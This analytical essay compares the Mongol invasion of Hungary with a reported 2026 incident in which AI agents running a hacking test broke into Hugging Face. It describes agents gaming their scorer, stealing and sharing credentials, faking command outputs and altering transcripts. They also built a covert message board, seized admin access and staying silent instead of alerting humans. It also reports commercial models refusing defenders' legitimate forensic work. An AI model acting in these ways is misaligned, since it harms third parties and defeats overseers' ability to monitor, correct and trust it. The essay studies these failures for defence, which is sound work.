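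But the agents sought administrator access only as a means of fooling the scorer, and METR found that they still had no general way to do that by 13 July, so the attack never achieved its aim. Hugging Face's response was only part of the reason. Many agent runs ended around the start of 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish, and activity against the company had fallen well before it shut the agents out.

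It is less clear what took up Hugging Face's 58 hours. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* relays a Wall Street Journal report that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. If so, Hugging Face noticed something on Saturday and spent most of the 58 hours working out what it meant and removing the agents. According to noze's summary, several security tools produced signals during the attack, but nobody rated them urgent enough or connected them. Both accounts could be true if someone saw a weak signal on Saturday and understood it later. The weekend probably added to the delay. Hugging Face said in its first announcement that it had changed its alerts so that serious ones would reach a person within minutes on any day of the week.

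Attribution took up none of this time. Hugging Face shut the agents out a week before it learned whose they were, because it could block them without knowing who owned them. In the four-part formula for response lag, the attribution term can therefore be zero for a defender that only has to protect its own systems. Attribution matters when the response has to reach the attacker, for example to shut the agents down at their source, sue their owner or retaliate. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) predicts that the same intrusion by a Chinese company's model would cause an international crisis. During the week in which nobody outside OpenAI could rule that out, a government that reacted quickly might have blamed the wrong country.

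OpenAI did much worse. When it began to stop the agents, they had been off Hugging Face's systems for six days, so its response did nothing to protect Hugging Face. The lag was more than 11 days, counted from the agents' return to the internet on 8 July. Nearly all of it came before the alert of 19 July, after which OpenAI took only about five and a half hours to stop the runs.

Part of OpenAI's trouble was that the activity at Hugging Face never set off an alarm at OpenAI. The alert of 19 July concerned OpenAI's own network. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, concludes that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate.

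When the alert came on 27 June, the responders saw the activity, knew which agents were behind it and could have stopped them, but judged that they didn't need to. This was probably because ExploitGym is a hacking test, so agents that scan a network look as if they are doing their job. The responders detected the activity in about a day and attributed it almost immediately, but their lag was still more than three weeks.

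On 5 July they believed the evidence and acted within hours, but they seem to have treated the problem as a fault in one piece of software. They repaired it and two days later gave the same kind of agents the same kind of task, and the agents found another way out. When a countermeasure takes effect and then fails, the timing has to start again from the failure, which the simple inequality does not allow for.

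OpenAI says the monitoring it has since installed would have caught the first relevant activity and paged its security team more than a day before the breach. If so, the team could have responded in time. The claim is plausible, but OpenAI made it after learning exactly what to look for, and the person who gets the page must still decide to stop the run, which nobody did on 27 June.

Judging by the daily counts, a response would have been easiest before the break-in. Of the roughly 17,600 actions that Hugging Face recovered, noze lists 3,779 on 9 July and 1,135 on 10 July, while the agents were setting up and looking for a way in, and 7,677 on 11 July, after they had found one. A defender had about three days before the break-in, counted from the agents' return to the internet. Hugging Face could not use that time because nearly everything was still happening on other companies' machines.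 OpenAI could have watched its own agents, but it did not know that anyone was under attack.

Hungary had a similar problem. The people best placed to observe the Mongols early lived in Rus' and on the steppe, and the Hungarians distrusted the refugees who brought news of them.

### Detecting and reconstructing the attack with AI

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that AI first detected the attack. A language model sorts through the constant stream of mostly harmless records from the company's security tools, looking for related signals, and it flagged the compromise after matching several of them. This is hard to reconcile fully with noze's summary, according to which the signals were never connected while the attack was running. Either way, the automatic sorting detected the agents only after they had broken in.

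Hugging Face next had to find out what the agents had done. This work belongs partly to the execution part of the lag, because a defender who does not know which credentials an intruder holds cannot be sure of having shut the intruder out. Hugging Face gave its log of more than 17,000 events to its own AI agents, which rebuilt the sequence of events, listed the credentials the attackers had touched and separated real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours, where such work would usually take days. Nobody could read 17,000 events carefully in an afternoon, but Hugging Face did not run the slower method for comparison, so the time saved is an estimate.

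Hugging Face was lucky to get part of its evidence. In the summary that Schneier on Security quotes, the company says it recovered some of the agents' own logs from the outside machine they had used as a base. Much of the material was encoded, and according to noze, a plain search found only a quarter of the secrets that Hugging Face found after decoding.

Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reports that Hugging Face's defenders first used Opus and Fable, two Anthropic models, and that the models refused much of the work. To analyse the attack, the investigators had to submit the attackers' real commands. Safeguards on commercial models are designed to block requests full of such commands, and they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

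Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download and run. This work led to a longer account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). Running the model on its own machines also kept the stolen credentials from leaving the company. Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and test such a model before they need one, but says it is not arguing against safety measures on commercial models.

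The refusals put the defenders at a disadvantage because the attacking agents were running with their safeguards off. Hugging Face does not say how many hours it lost, so the effect on its lag could be trivial or serious. As with Béla and the Cumans, the defenders lost useful help because of a rule of thumb for spotting enemies. This problem should be easier to fix, because an AI company can verify a security team's identity in advance and give it wider access, whereas the Hungarians had no good way to check what the Cumans intended.

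AI did not give Hugging Face a general advantage in speed. The attacking agents also multiplied the evidence it had to read. Forlini notes that most of their 17,600 actions failed. These failures produced signals, and so many of them should have made the attack easy to notice. But each failure took an agent seconds, and a person or system at Hugging Face had to decide whether it mattered.

### Time to notice and time to disclose

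Accounts of these incidents often confuse two delays. Time to notice runs from the start of an attack until the victim or the agents' owner realises what is happening. Time to disclose runs from then until they tell the people affected, a government or the public. Only time to notice is part of the response lag of whoever noticed, but time to disclose adds to everyone else's, because other possible victims cannot react to an attack they have not heard of.

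OpenAI was slow to connect its agents with the attack, but it went public a day after making the connection. Hugging Face went public three days after it shut the agents out.

In other incidents that came to light in 2026, the people concerned took far longer to find out. One began on 18 June and involved a portal for Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic had disclosed on the 30th of that month that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. Another involved Google's Gemini models and three companies.

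| Incident | Began | Later date | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, by OpenAI's agents | 11 July | 16 July: victim discloses | 5 days |
| The same, from OpenAI's side | 11 July | 21 July: OpenAI discloses | 10 days |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | 10 September: government learns of it | 84 days |
| Three organisations, by Anthropic's models | April | 30 July: Anthropic discloses | 91 to 120 days |
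| Three companies, Google's Gemini | May | September: confirmation | 93 to 152 days |

The ranges in the last two rows allow for any starting day in the month, and in Gemini's case for any day in September.

The last three intervals are each more than twice as long as the Mongols took to get from the Verecke Pass to victory at Muhi. But the dates do not show how much of that time went to noticing the problem and how much to deciding whether to report it. Eighty-four days could mean that nobody noticed for 83 days and then someone reported it at once, or equally that someone noticed on the first day and spent the other 83 deciding whether to tell the government. Better monitoring would help in the first case, and a legal deadline for reporting would help in the second. The date of a company's confirmation is even less informative, since the company may be confirming something that others have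 already made public.

The table probably understates the usual lag. It includes only incidents that someone has noticed and reported, so an attack that began in April and is still undetected would be missing. The sample is also small, and an accident in a company's own tests may be discovered differently from a deliberate attack.

Disclosure can still help the side that was slow to notice. OpenAI's enquiry came one day after Hugging Face's announcement, and when its responders found the stolen credentials on 20 July, they knew whom to ask. If Hugging Face had kept quiet, OpenAI would still have had its 19 July alert, which its own network triggered, but it might have taken much longer to learn that its agents had broken into someone else's systems.

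### How far defenders can trust the records

An AI agent records far more about itself than a medieval army did. A Mongol rider gave orders by word of mouth and left behind hoofprints and witnesses, many of whom had reason to exaggerate. After the July intrusion, METR received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and written reasoning, along with more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. From these, METR could identify which agent first found working credentials and read the reasoning many of the others wrote when they joined in, which is more detail than anyone will ever have about Batu's council of war.

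However, the records helped mostly after the attack, because logs reduce surprise only if someone checks them before an attack ends. OpenAI's machines held the evidence against the agents throughout, but it did not speed up the company's response, since no person or program was examining it for the right signs.

The attacker's side also holds the best records. OpenAI could read its agents' reasoning, but Hugging Face had only its own logs and what it salvaged from the outside machine. Based on these, it described the intruder as a single agent, while METR counted roughly 700. A criminal who runs a downloaded model on private hardware will not hand over transcripts, so the victim would be closer to Béla's position than METR was.

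Even a full set of transcripts may not be entirely accurate. METR found clear evidence that agents had altered parts of the record in at least 96 of the transcripts it examined, or about 7 per cent. Every alteration it saw was a small and obvious test, but it could not rule out larger ones, because a successful falsification would be hard to spot and its search had already missed at least one case that it found by other means. The agents' stated purpose was to fool the automatic scorer, and METR saw no sign in their reasoning that they were trying to deceive people. A false record can still mislead an investigator, even if the agent did not intend it to.

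OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. METR says that agents did alter outputs in the transcripts it received. Both statements can be true if OpenAI's monitors read a different copy of the record from METR's, but neither organisation says so. Until someone explains the difference, METR's finding deserves more weight, because it is specific and METR had less at stake.

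METR's method adds some doubt about the 7 per cent figure. The transcripts were so long that METR had to leave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It found that these agents made errors and tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. METR noticed no lies from them, but was not confident that it would have caught any. The true share is therefore probably somewhat higher than 7 per cent, as METR itself expects.

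Mistakes can spoil evidence too. A note on SANS's *SEC536*, the page for a security training course, warns that an AI attacker may fabricate evidence in bulk without meaning to. The note therefore recommends rebuilding damaged systems from clean copies as safer than trusting a reconstructed attack path that the AI may have partly hallucinated. Rebuilding this way also shortens the execution part of the lag, since the defender can start before the history of the attack is complete.

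The most useful record may be the agents' written reasoning, if a monitor reads it live. In July the agents wrote plainly that their actions were out of bounds, and OpenAI calls their reasoning about deception highly explicit. For a defender, reading it is like listening in the enemy commander's tent, which no Hungarian king could do. A monitor that read the reasoning on 8 July would have had a three-day head start on the break-in.

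There are two reasons not to count on this. First, METR quotes an agent that wondered whether its thoughts were logged at all, so some of the openness may have depended on an impression that nobody would look. Second, OpenAI reports in *Safety overview: GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship, released two months after the intrusion, is harder to monitor. The July agents may therefore have been unusually easy to monitor.

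## Communication between riders and between AI agents

Faster couriers speed up an attack only when a column has to wait for their messages before it can act.

The Mongols sent messages over three ranges. Units within sight of one another used flags by day and torches by night, according to Slappy, and an order arrived in seconds. Across the empire, riders carried business that could wait for months. In the autumn of 1240, for example, Ögedei called the princes Güyük and Möngke home from the western campaign. Pow thinks the surviving story of some princes insulting Batu at a feast goes back to a report Batu sent to Ögedei. The third range was the few hundred kilometres between columns. Flags could not cover that distance, and a rider normally took days, which was too slow for a battle that lasted hours.

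### Did messengers link Legnica and Muhi?

The Mongols won at Legnica and Muhi within two days of each other. Slappy takes this timing as proof that the two armies were in contact and quotes the writer John Man in support. Man says the armies kept in constant touch across 450 kilometres of hostile country, including 200 kilometres of snowy mountains in what is now Slovakia. He says news of Legnica reached Sübedei in 36 hours, a rate of 300 kilometres a day.

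If the courier left Legnica at six in the evening on 9 April, the day of the battle, his arrival time at Muhi depends on whose speed he rode at.

| Assumed speed | Time for 450 km | Arrival at Muhi |
|---|---|---|
| Gürer's mounted soldier, about 107 km a day | 101 hours | 11 p.m. on 13 April |
| Man's courier, 300 km a day | 36 hours | 6 a.m. on 11 April |
| Marco Polo's urgent couriers, 250 miles a day | 27 hours | 9 p.m. on 10 April |

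At the speed Man gives, the news would have arrived when the Mongols had already crossed the river and were attacking the camp. Couriers riding at the speed Polo reports would have arrived in time, but Pow rejects that figure even for the western steppe, and the Slovak mountains were less suited to relay stations. By Pow's dates, the northern column didn't come south through Moravia until late April or May.

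Man's reasoning for the 36-hour figure is also circular. He assumes that the commanders coordinated the battles and calculates from that how fast a courier must have ridden, so the figure can't be evidence that there was a courier.

The alternative is a plan agreed beforehand. Pow does not argue this directly for Legnica and Muhi, but the dates he assembles favour it. One force took Rodna, in northern Transylvania, on 31 March, and another entered Transylvania from the south on 1 April. (Pow puts Kadan with the northern force, whereas Slappy has him in Poland.) The southern force took Sibiu on 11 April, the same day as the victory at Muhi. So at least three separated columns had important successes within three days, and coordinating them by courier would have taken more riders, crossing more mountains, than coordinating Legnica and Muhi alone.

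A plan could hardly have fixed the day of a battle, though, because the date also depended on the enemy. Duke Henry of Silesia had to assemble his army before anyone could fight him at Legnica, and Béla had to follow the Mongol vanguard to the Sajó. The closeness of the two dates is probably partly chance. If two battles each fell on a random day of a 30-day campaign, they would come within two days of each other about 16 per cent of the time. Mongol armies had won victories a day apart before, and nobody could have timed those, because one ended a pursuit and the other a siege. On 4 March 1238 one army caught and killed the prince of Vladimir after a long chase, and on 5 March another army, far away, took the town of Torzhok after besieging it for two weeks.

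The campaign in Rus' also shows how columns can act together without couriers. The friar Julian reported in 1237 that four Mongol armies were stationed around the Rus' principalities, waiting for the rivers and swamps to freeze. A hard frost could serve as a shared signal because it would reach every column at about the same time and defenders could not intercept it.

An agreed plan, with each commander free to fight when he could, explains the Mongol victories of April 1241 better than express riders do. Messengers surely passed between the columns at times, but the victories did not depend on them. The drawback of such a plan was that a column in trouble could not call for help. Pow thinks Batu and Sübedei may have fought at Muhi without the other contingents, and Batu came close to giving up.

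### Messages and similarity

AI agents can exchange messages or follow a plan, as the Mongols did. Copies of one model can also coordinate because they are so similar. Given the same facts and goal, they tend to reach the same decision, so each can predict what the others will do without hearing from them. Even Mongol officers who had trained together in the guard were far less alike than two copies of a program.

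Similar reasoning helps agents when they should all do the same thing, but it is a problem when they need to divide up work. Suppose ten copies have ten leads to investigate. If they reason identically, they all pick the most promising lead. If each picks at random, they cover six or seven leads on average. If each can post which lead it is taking, they cover all ten. Mongol commanders dealt with this problem by giving each column its own route before setting out.

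The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had no such plan, because OpenAI meant to keep them apart. METR's account contains evidence of both kinds of coordination.

The agents were similar enough that some invented the same things independently. An agent calling itself PHASEONE10841 started the main message board without knowing that other agents had set up a smaller one about five hours earlier. Two agents separately thought of creating a personal mailbox, also about five hours apart. At least three agents seem to have worked out how to fake the output of their own commands before another agent published a method that caught on. The agents also understood one another's notes very well. The first message on the main board was a string of abbreviations asking for ideas about a software bug, and others soon understood how to reply. METR suggests that they may have shared unspoken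 context because they were the same or similar models working on the same or similar tasks.

This evidence is suggestive but not very clean. METR reconstructed most of the times, so the order of the inventions could be wrong. Agents that face the same obstacle with the same tools may find the same workaround even if they are quite different internally, and METR notes that other companies' agents have improvised message boards too. The research model was also not new to the problem, since OpenAI says it had been in training during the weeks when agents were using an earlier board.

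The evidence for messages is stronger, because the agents shared some information that others could not have deduced. A password is an arbitrary string, so a second agent could not arrive at it just by thinking like the first. The agent that found the Hugging Face credentials on 10 July posted them. Early the next morning it found a way to extract files from a Hugging Face server, and another agent reproduced the method and posted it. At that point about 20 per cent of the agents on the board were taking part in the attack, and by the afternoon more than 90 per cent had joined.

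Few of the agents needed an order to join. METR had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, allowing more than one motive for each. By this classification, which METR didn't check in detail, 97 wanted access to the automatic scorer or information about it, while only 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labour. Similar agents with similar problems read the news in the post and reacted to it in the same way. This redirected hundreds of agents within a few hours, whereas even Man's courier needed a day and a half to tell one general about one battle.

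### How the board worked as an organisation

Agents could create folders in Artifactory, the service that supplied them with software, so they improvised the board by writing messages as folder names. They started each name with "zz" because their usual tool listed entries in reverse alphabetical order, which put the messages at the top. To share a file, an agent cut it into pieces and posted each piece as a separate folder name. The 5,855 files that METR identified took up more than a million entries.

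Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, not counting files. After six hours, 76 agents had posted 1,953 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Part of this growth came from further batches of agents that OpenAI launched on 10 and 11 July. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents in all, so the great majority never took part.

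About ten hours in, a new agent arrived with the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger budget of computing time. The founder sent it a compressed file of notes and left the work to it. The new agent became the board's most important coordinator. It split the effort to fool the scorer into several lines of work, appointed agents to lead them, and let those agents delegate further. METR estimates that it sent about 10 per cent of all assignments while it was active. By METR's estimate, its share fell from nearly 20 per cent on 9 July to about 5 per cent on 11 July, when other coordinators took charge of the attack on Hugging Face. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to it.

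Some of this work required more than one agent, because an agent stops running when it submits its answer and never sees how the scorer treats it. One agent proposed leaving behind a trip-wire, a small script that would post a note to the board when the scorer read the answer file. The successor told other agents to recruit volunteers that were nearly out of budget, and some recruiters pressured them heavily. One volunteer's script eventually captured the beginning of the command that ran the scorer. The agent that proposed the idea removed its own trip-wire minutes before submitting because it judged the risk to its own result too high.

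The agents also made rules that let an agent own a shared item, place a hold on it, or veto another agent's plan. In one case, the owner of a modified program stopped responding after the program vanished from the team's store. A teammate had a spare copy but hesitated to break the rule that only the owner could write there. It looked up how long an earlier agent had waited, announced a countdown, received no veto, and uploaded the copy. The owner later returned and thanked the teammate. In another case, an agent asked to email the owner of a private dataset, another agent vetoed this as social engineering, and the first agent obeyed.

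The rules depended on agents being patient enough to follow them. One agent announced a risky action and allowed about 40 seconds for objections, too little time for agents busy with other work to respond. Another found that someone had overwritten its files despite its hold. On 13 July, after an agent had accidentally posted under another's name, agents began to sign important messages cryptographically. At least 19 posted keys, and they sent 429 signed messages that day. However, METR found one agent that acted on a signature apparently without verifying it.

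Few agents refused to take part. METR describes one agent that called the activity malicious and stayed out of it, and another that kept using stolen credentials but decided not to touch the controls that could reboot or delete Hugging Face's machines. Over 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack joined in. Between three and six agents considered alerting a human or reporting the activity, but none did. Refugees from the steppe had warned Hungary of the Mongols, but defenders could not expect a similar warning from a deserting agent.

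These numbers are less exact than they look. METR had a bit over 90 per cent of the activity on the board, and only 20 exact times to check its reconstructed ones against. AI agents did much of METR's reading. One missed a large amount of data for some time, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. METR also worries that the agents made the coordination sound more impressive than it was. The growth figures are more reliable than the shares of assignments, because they come from counting entries, while the shares depend on a program's estimate of what each message meant.

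### Duplicated work and shared mistakes

The successor complained in its reasoning of "too many duplicate efforts", as the example of the ten leads predicts for similar agents. Assigning work helped, but agents still had to find their assignments. By 9 July the list of messages at the top level had reached 14 megabytes, and the mailboxes were an attempt to cope with its size. If all 1,200 agents had read each of the roughly 63,000 messages that were not files, they would have done about 76 million readings. Iran's relay stations ran short of horses when traffic was too heavy, whereas the board could carry the messages but the agents could read only a limited number of them.

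Mistakes spread on the board as easily as discoveries. The agents' containers, the closed-off environments in which they worked, sometimes reset without warning, and several agents tried to predict when. One used the gap between two waves of resets to predict another and persuaded others to speed up their plans, but the wave didn't come. Agents also used the board to correct mistakes. They quickly debunked a similar forecast, and a theory that memory errors caused the resets lost support as counterexamples came in. When one volunteer tried to trigger a reset and never returned, others began warning everyone about ten minutes later not to repeat the test.

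According to METR, the agents had a general way to produce the answers within four hours. Their most consequential mistake, which hardly any of them questioned, was thinking that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained by cheating. OpenAI had set up no such check, so any agent could have submitted its answer and received full marks. This misunderstanding led to most of the research that followed and was much of the reason for attacking Hugging Face.

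The agents had got the idea from the published paper on the test, which many of them interpreted the same way. PHASEONE10841 then passed it to its successor as an established fact. Messages correct an error when somebody on the network knows better or has seen something the others haven't. A thousand similar agents reading the same document provide little more of a check than one. The trip-wires could have exposed the mistake, but METR didn't find that they had done so by 13 July.

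It is hard to say how much the board sped up the attack. METR believes the agents reached some milestones that even a long-running single agent probably could not have, but it cannot tell how much of the coordination helped and how much distracted them. Nobody has settled the question by running the same agents on the same tasks without the board. Sharing the stolen credentials certainly saved time, but hundreds of agents also spent days trying to get past a check that didn't exist.

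### Who owned the channel

The biggest difference from the Mongols is who controlled the route. The yam belonged to the empire that used it, and an enemy had to send men to cut it. The board ran on OpenAI's own server, so if OpenAI recognized what the board was, it could read it, copy it or switch it off without sending anyone.

Responders shut down an earlier message board more or less by accident. They took Artifactory offline on 5 July to deal with a break-in, and replacing it with a clean version also erased every message. For the Mongol relay network, this would be like losing every station in one night.

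The agents were posting again by 17:00 on 8 July. The earliest of the new runs in METR's records had begun at about 21:00 the evening before, so the agents took at most 20 hours to resume. The old board kept notes in files, and the main new one kept them in folder names. Wiping the server removed the agents' notes but not what the model had learned in training about leaving notes for other agents. Agents also passed messages through at least one other part of Artifactory, an outside file service and datasets on Hugging Face. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95 per cent of what they exchanged through Artifactory, so these other routes probably mattered little in July, but they would have remained available if someone had closed the main board.

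Instead of just closing the board, an owner who understood it could have posted a false order to stop in the main coordinator's name. Until the agents began signing messages, anyone able to write to the server could post under any name, and the agents often obeyed a hold or a veto. A false order might have delayed hundreds of them, in line with Boyd's advice to stretch out the adversary's time. Nobody tried this, so its effect is unknown. Removing the coordinators seems to have worked. The runs that ended early on 12 July included those of all eleven agents that METR's analysis identified as the attack's main coordinators, and activity dropped sharply. Poor results from Hugging Face also contributed to the drop.

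This advantage has two limits. First, the agents had obtained administrator credentials for Artifactory by 13 July, so they were on the way to controlling their own channel, although OpenAI could still have cut the power. Second, criminals who run agents on their own machines would own the message board from the start.

The Mongols did not control every route they used either. They ran the yam, their courier relay, behind the front, but a courier from Legnica to Muhi would have crossed country that no Mongol force held. Sübedei did not have to depend on such a courier because the plan was already agreed. Agents that expect to lose their board could likewise agree in advance on who does what and where to meet if it disappears. The July agents had only begun to prepare this way. They backed up their notes but kept the backups on the board itself.

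## Supply, computing power and physical limits

An army that carries its food in wagons moves at the speed of the wagons. If ox-carts make 20 kilometres a day, the army takes 15 days to cover 300 kilometres, while riders at Gürer's 107 kilometres a day take about three. The leading Mongol columns lived off the land, so they could attack without waiting for wagons.

The steppe horses in those columns needed only grass. HistoryNet estimates that each soldier had five horses, of which he rode one, loaded two and rested two. One sheep gave him about 120 days of meat at half a pound a day, and the mares gave about 280 days of fermented milk. Horses that had just fattened on fresh pasture could keep a column going for about a week with little attention to supplies, so it was well worth leaving the strip outside Hungary ungrazed. Milk supplies were probably below these averages in 1241, because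 the Mongols broke through the Verecke Pass in March and the foaling season starts in June.

Only the front of the army was this light. The *a'urughs* followed behind, a slow host of families, flocks and ox-drawn carts, some carrying siege equipment. Genghis Khan's grandson Hülegü left Mongolia in 1255 and took more than two years to reach Baghdad. Officials went ahead to secure grazing, and Mongol garrisons along the route moved off their own pastures to let him through. His army sometimes surged ahead of the carts for a month or more, but it needed the equipment they carried to besiege Baghdad.

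The need for grass also forced the Mongols to spread out. After the Hungarian campaign, Batu's camp got its daily milk from 30 outlying camps, each a day's journey away and with 100 mares. A Chinese writer of the period estimated that one mare's milk fed three men, so those 3,000 mares would have fed about 9,000 people. An army of tens of thousands could not stay in one place for long. HistoryNet argues that Mongol commanders used this to their advantage, since columns that had to graze apart could also attack from several sides. But a scattered force needs time to gather, and one that must keep moving is poorly suited to guarding a conquered country.

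### Did the Mongols run out of grass in 1242?

If poor pasture drove the Mongols out of Hungary, the same foraging that made them fast also limited how long they could stay. The historian Denis Sinor argued in 1972 that the Great Hungarian Plain could not feed the horses of an army large enough to hold the kingdom. Ulf Büntgen and Nicola Di Cosmo later used tree rings to argue that a cold, wet spell in early 1242 made it too hard to feed men and animals.

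In *Contextualizing the Mongol Invasion of Hungary in 1241–42* (2018), Laszlovszky, Pow and colleagues doubt that either explanation is the main cause. They call Sinor's calculation highly speculative and say that later livestock figures don't support it. They accept that the weather turned cold and wet, but attribute the famine that followed to human actions. Thomas of Split, a churchman of the time, wrote that peasants who had fled their fields could not harvest in 1241 or sow in 1242. A friar who visited Mongol territory a few years later reported that famine followed the Mongols into every country they destroyed. The best-documented effect of the cold was that it froze the Danube, which helped the Mongols cross. Laszlovszky and colleagues note that Büntgen and Di Cosmo replied in print to an earlier version of this criticism.

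The point about famine is convincing about the weather, but a famine that the Mongols caused could still have hurt them. They let some peasants bring in the harvest of 1241 so they could take it, and according to a later chronicler they seized the plough animals. An army that does this will find less to take the following year. The timing of the withdrawal is a problem for Sinor's argument, however, because the Mongols stayed on the plain through the summer, autumn and winter, then left in spring, when new grass normally appears.

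The theory that the Mongols withdrew because Ögedei died rests mostly on a report that another friar, John of Plano Carpini, wrote a few years later. There are also doubts about whether the news could have arrived in time. Laszlovszky and colleagues allow that rumours of the khan's illness may have played some part. Timothy May suggests that the Mongols had limited aims and expected conquest to take several invasions. They did return to Hungary in force, but not until 1285, a long gap between waves.

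Laszlovszky and colleagues give Hungarian resistance more weight than most historians writing in English. King Béla later told the pope that the Danube line had held for ten months, and Master Roger describes defenders breaking the ice day after day. On the open plain, peasants from 70 villages gathered at Pereg and held out for a week. The Mongols had to besiege at least five strongholds between Oradea and Cenad. Across the Danube they found many more, whose defenders wrote to Rome for help but sounded confident. On the coast, Prince Kadan failed to capture the king.

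Greg Rogers, who sorted these theories in the 1990s, warned that the resistance theory obviously appeals to some modern scholars, presumably for patriotic reasons. Still, Chinese and Latin sources both report that the Mongols nearly fled during the battle of Muhi. Laszlovszky and colleagues conclude that several causes worked together. Resistance seems the best supported, and supply trouble is a plausible second. The army's 30-day advance to Muhi depended largely on what it had brought. To stay, it had to cross a defended river, take fortified places and feed its animals locally, and speed helped much less with these tasks.

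### What an AI agent consumes

An AI agent depends on specialised chips and electricity, much as a Mongol army depended on grass for its horses, and somebody has to pay for them. It also needs accounts on the services it uses. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026), a paper about agents that would earn enough to cover their own costs, lists the bills as running the model, other computing, storage and transaction fees, plus a reserve for months when income falls short. Banks require a human identity, which an agent lacks, so the paper assumes payment in cryptocurrency. The agent would then depend on finding cloud companies that accept cryptocurrency.

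The price of using AI models is falling quickly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, reports that a million tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads and writes) from GPT-3.5 cost $20 in late 2022. By early 2025, a million tokens from a better model cost about four cents. A hypothetical attack that used a billion tokens would have cost $20,000 in late 2022 and about $40 in early 2025. An attacker who needs the most capable model saves much less, because these prices compare models of roughly similar ability.

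Who can cut an agent off depends on whose machines it uses.

| Where the agent runs | Who pays | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|
| Its developer's machines | the developer | the developer |
| Rented machines | the customer | the customer or the cloud company |
| Machines used without permission | their owner | the owner, after noticing |

A developer has the most direct control over an agent and the best records. A cloud company can close an account, but it has little reason to look closely at a customer who pays on time. The owner of a hijacked machine would want to stop the agent but may not know it is there. The response time therefore depends on whose computers the agent runs on, even if the agent and its attack are identical.

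### How far the July 2026 agents foraged

The agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on computing power that OpenAI provided, partly through a public cloud, so they never had to find their own. They did gather access along the way. On 10 July, according to OpenAI, one agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them for the other agents. From 9 to 13 July, agents also kept files in a stranger's account at another company, using a credential that was already public.

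The agents resembled foragers in that they used what they found instead of waiting for supplies. But horses use up grass, whereas hundreds of agents could share 14 credentials without using them up. An owner can also cancel a credential remotely, while a ruler had no such way to cut off pasture. The closest steppe equivalent to cancelling credentials is scorched earth. HistoryNet recounts Herodotus' story of the Scythians, earlier nomads who laid waste to their own country as they retreated before a Persian army. Hugging Face got a similar effect with far less loss by replacing stolen credentials, and it could still use its own systems.

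The comparison is weakest for computing power. A Mongol column kept its horses whatever happened in Karakorum, but OpenAI rationed its agents' computing time and could end a run at any moment. The agents ran commands on Hugging Face's machines, while the models that chose those commands stayed on OpenAI's side. Even if the agents picked up tools elsewhere, they still depended on OpenAI for the computing power that ran the models.

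OpenAI still needed ten days to find and shut down every copy, even though it was searching its own machines. It began to stop the hacking tests within hours of the alert on 19 July. By 23 July it believed it had shut down all work with that family of models, and it had locked away their weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model and of others derived from it. On 29 July it shut down one more version, which had seen little traffic and which it had missed in the earlier count.

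An incident on 19 July also suggests how an owner might lose control. Agents running on a different OpenAI model found keys that earlier agents had left in a shared software service and used them to regain administrator access. They then obtained credentials for OpenAI's cloud account and set up new network equipment there. This comes closer to foraging for computing power than anything at Hugging Face, because the agents were creating resources on their owner's account. OpenAI could still close the account, but only if it noticed what the agents were doing.

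### Could agents keep themselves running?

To keep running without its owner, an agent would need a copy of its weights, machines to run them on and a way to stay on those machines. RepliBench, a set of 20 evaluations from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), tests such skills. The tasks include passing the identity checks that financial services require and buying computing power from a cloud company. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time across 11 of these evaluations. By summer 2025, two models exceeded 60 per cent.

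These figures are for separate components of replication. AISI explains that RepliBench does not test the whole sequence and simulates payment and cloud services where possible. Failing at a component rules out replication, but an agent that can do each one may still fail to complete the sequence. If replication had four stages and an agent succeeded at each 60 per cent of the time, independently, it would complete all four in about 13 per cent of attempts. The models did better at obtaining money and computing power than at copying themselves onto new machines and staying there. AISI concludes that they are "currently unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions", where they would have to finish the sequence without anyone noticing.

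That caveat concerns models from 2025, and in later experiments models have come closer to completing the full sequence. On 12 October 2026 Anthropic published experiments on small models and poorly secured household devices such as smart ovens and television boxes. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights) could do the separate steps but struggled to complete the sequence. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed it in simplified tests with some security steps removed. GLM-5.2 is the downloadable model that Hugging Face used to investigate the July attack.

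One model with 9 billion parameters ran on eight of the nine types of hardware that Anthropic tried, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic warns small AI models may soon self-replicate on smart home devices*. Anthropic says that no fully autonomous replicator exists today, but it expects one to be possible by the end of 2026 if small models keep improving at their past rate. It expects compact versions that carry their own weights to follow soon after. Whoever hosts a model can cut off an agent that copies its program but calls on that model remotely. An agent that carries its own weights has no such supply line. The forecast extends a trend from simplified tests, so the date is shaky, though the direction is probably right.

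Such an agent would be both slow and hard to remove. Anthropic expects it to spread gradually and notes that nobody could shut it down centrally. Both sides of the inequality therefore grow. Suppose running on household devices makes the hypothetical ten-hour attack 100 times slower, so that it takes about 42 days. A bank that responds within three days would stop it easily. But if the defence requires millions of people to update their ovens, the attack may still finish first.

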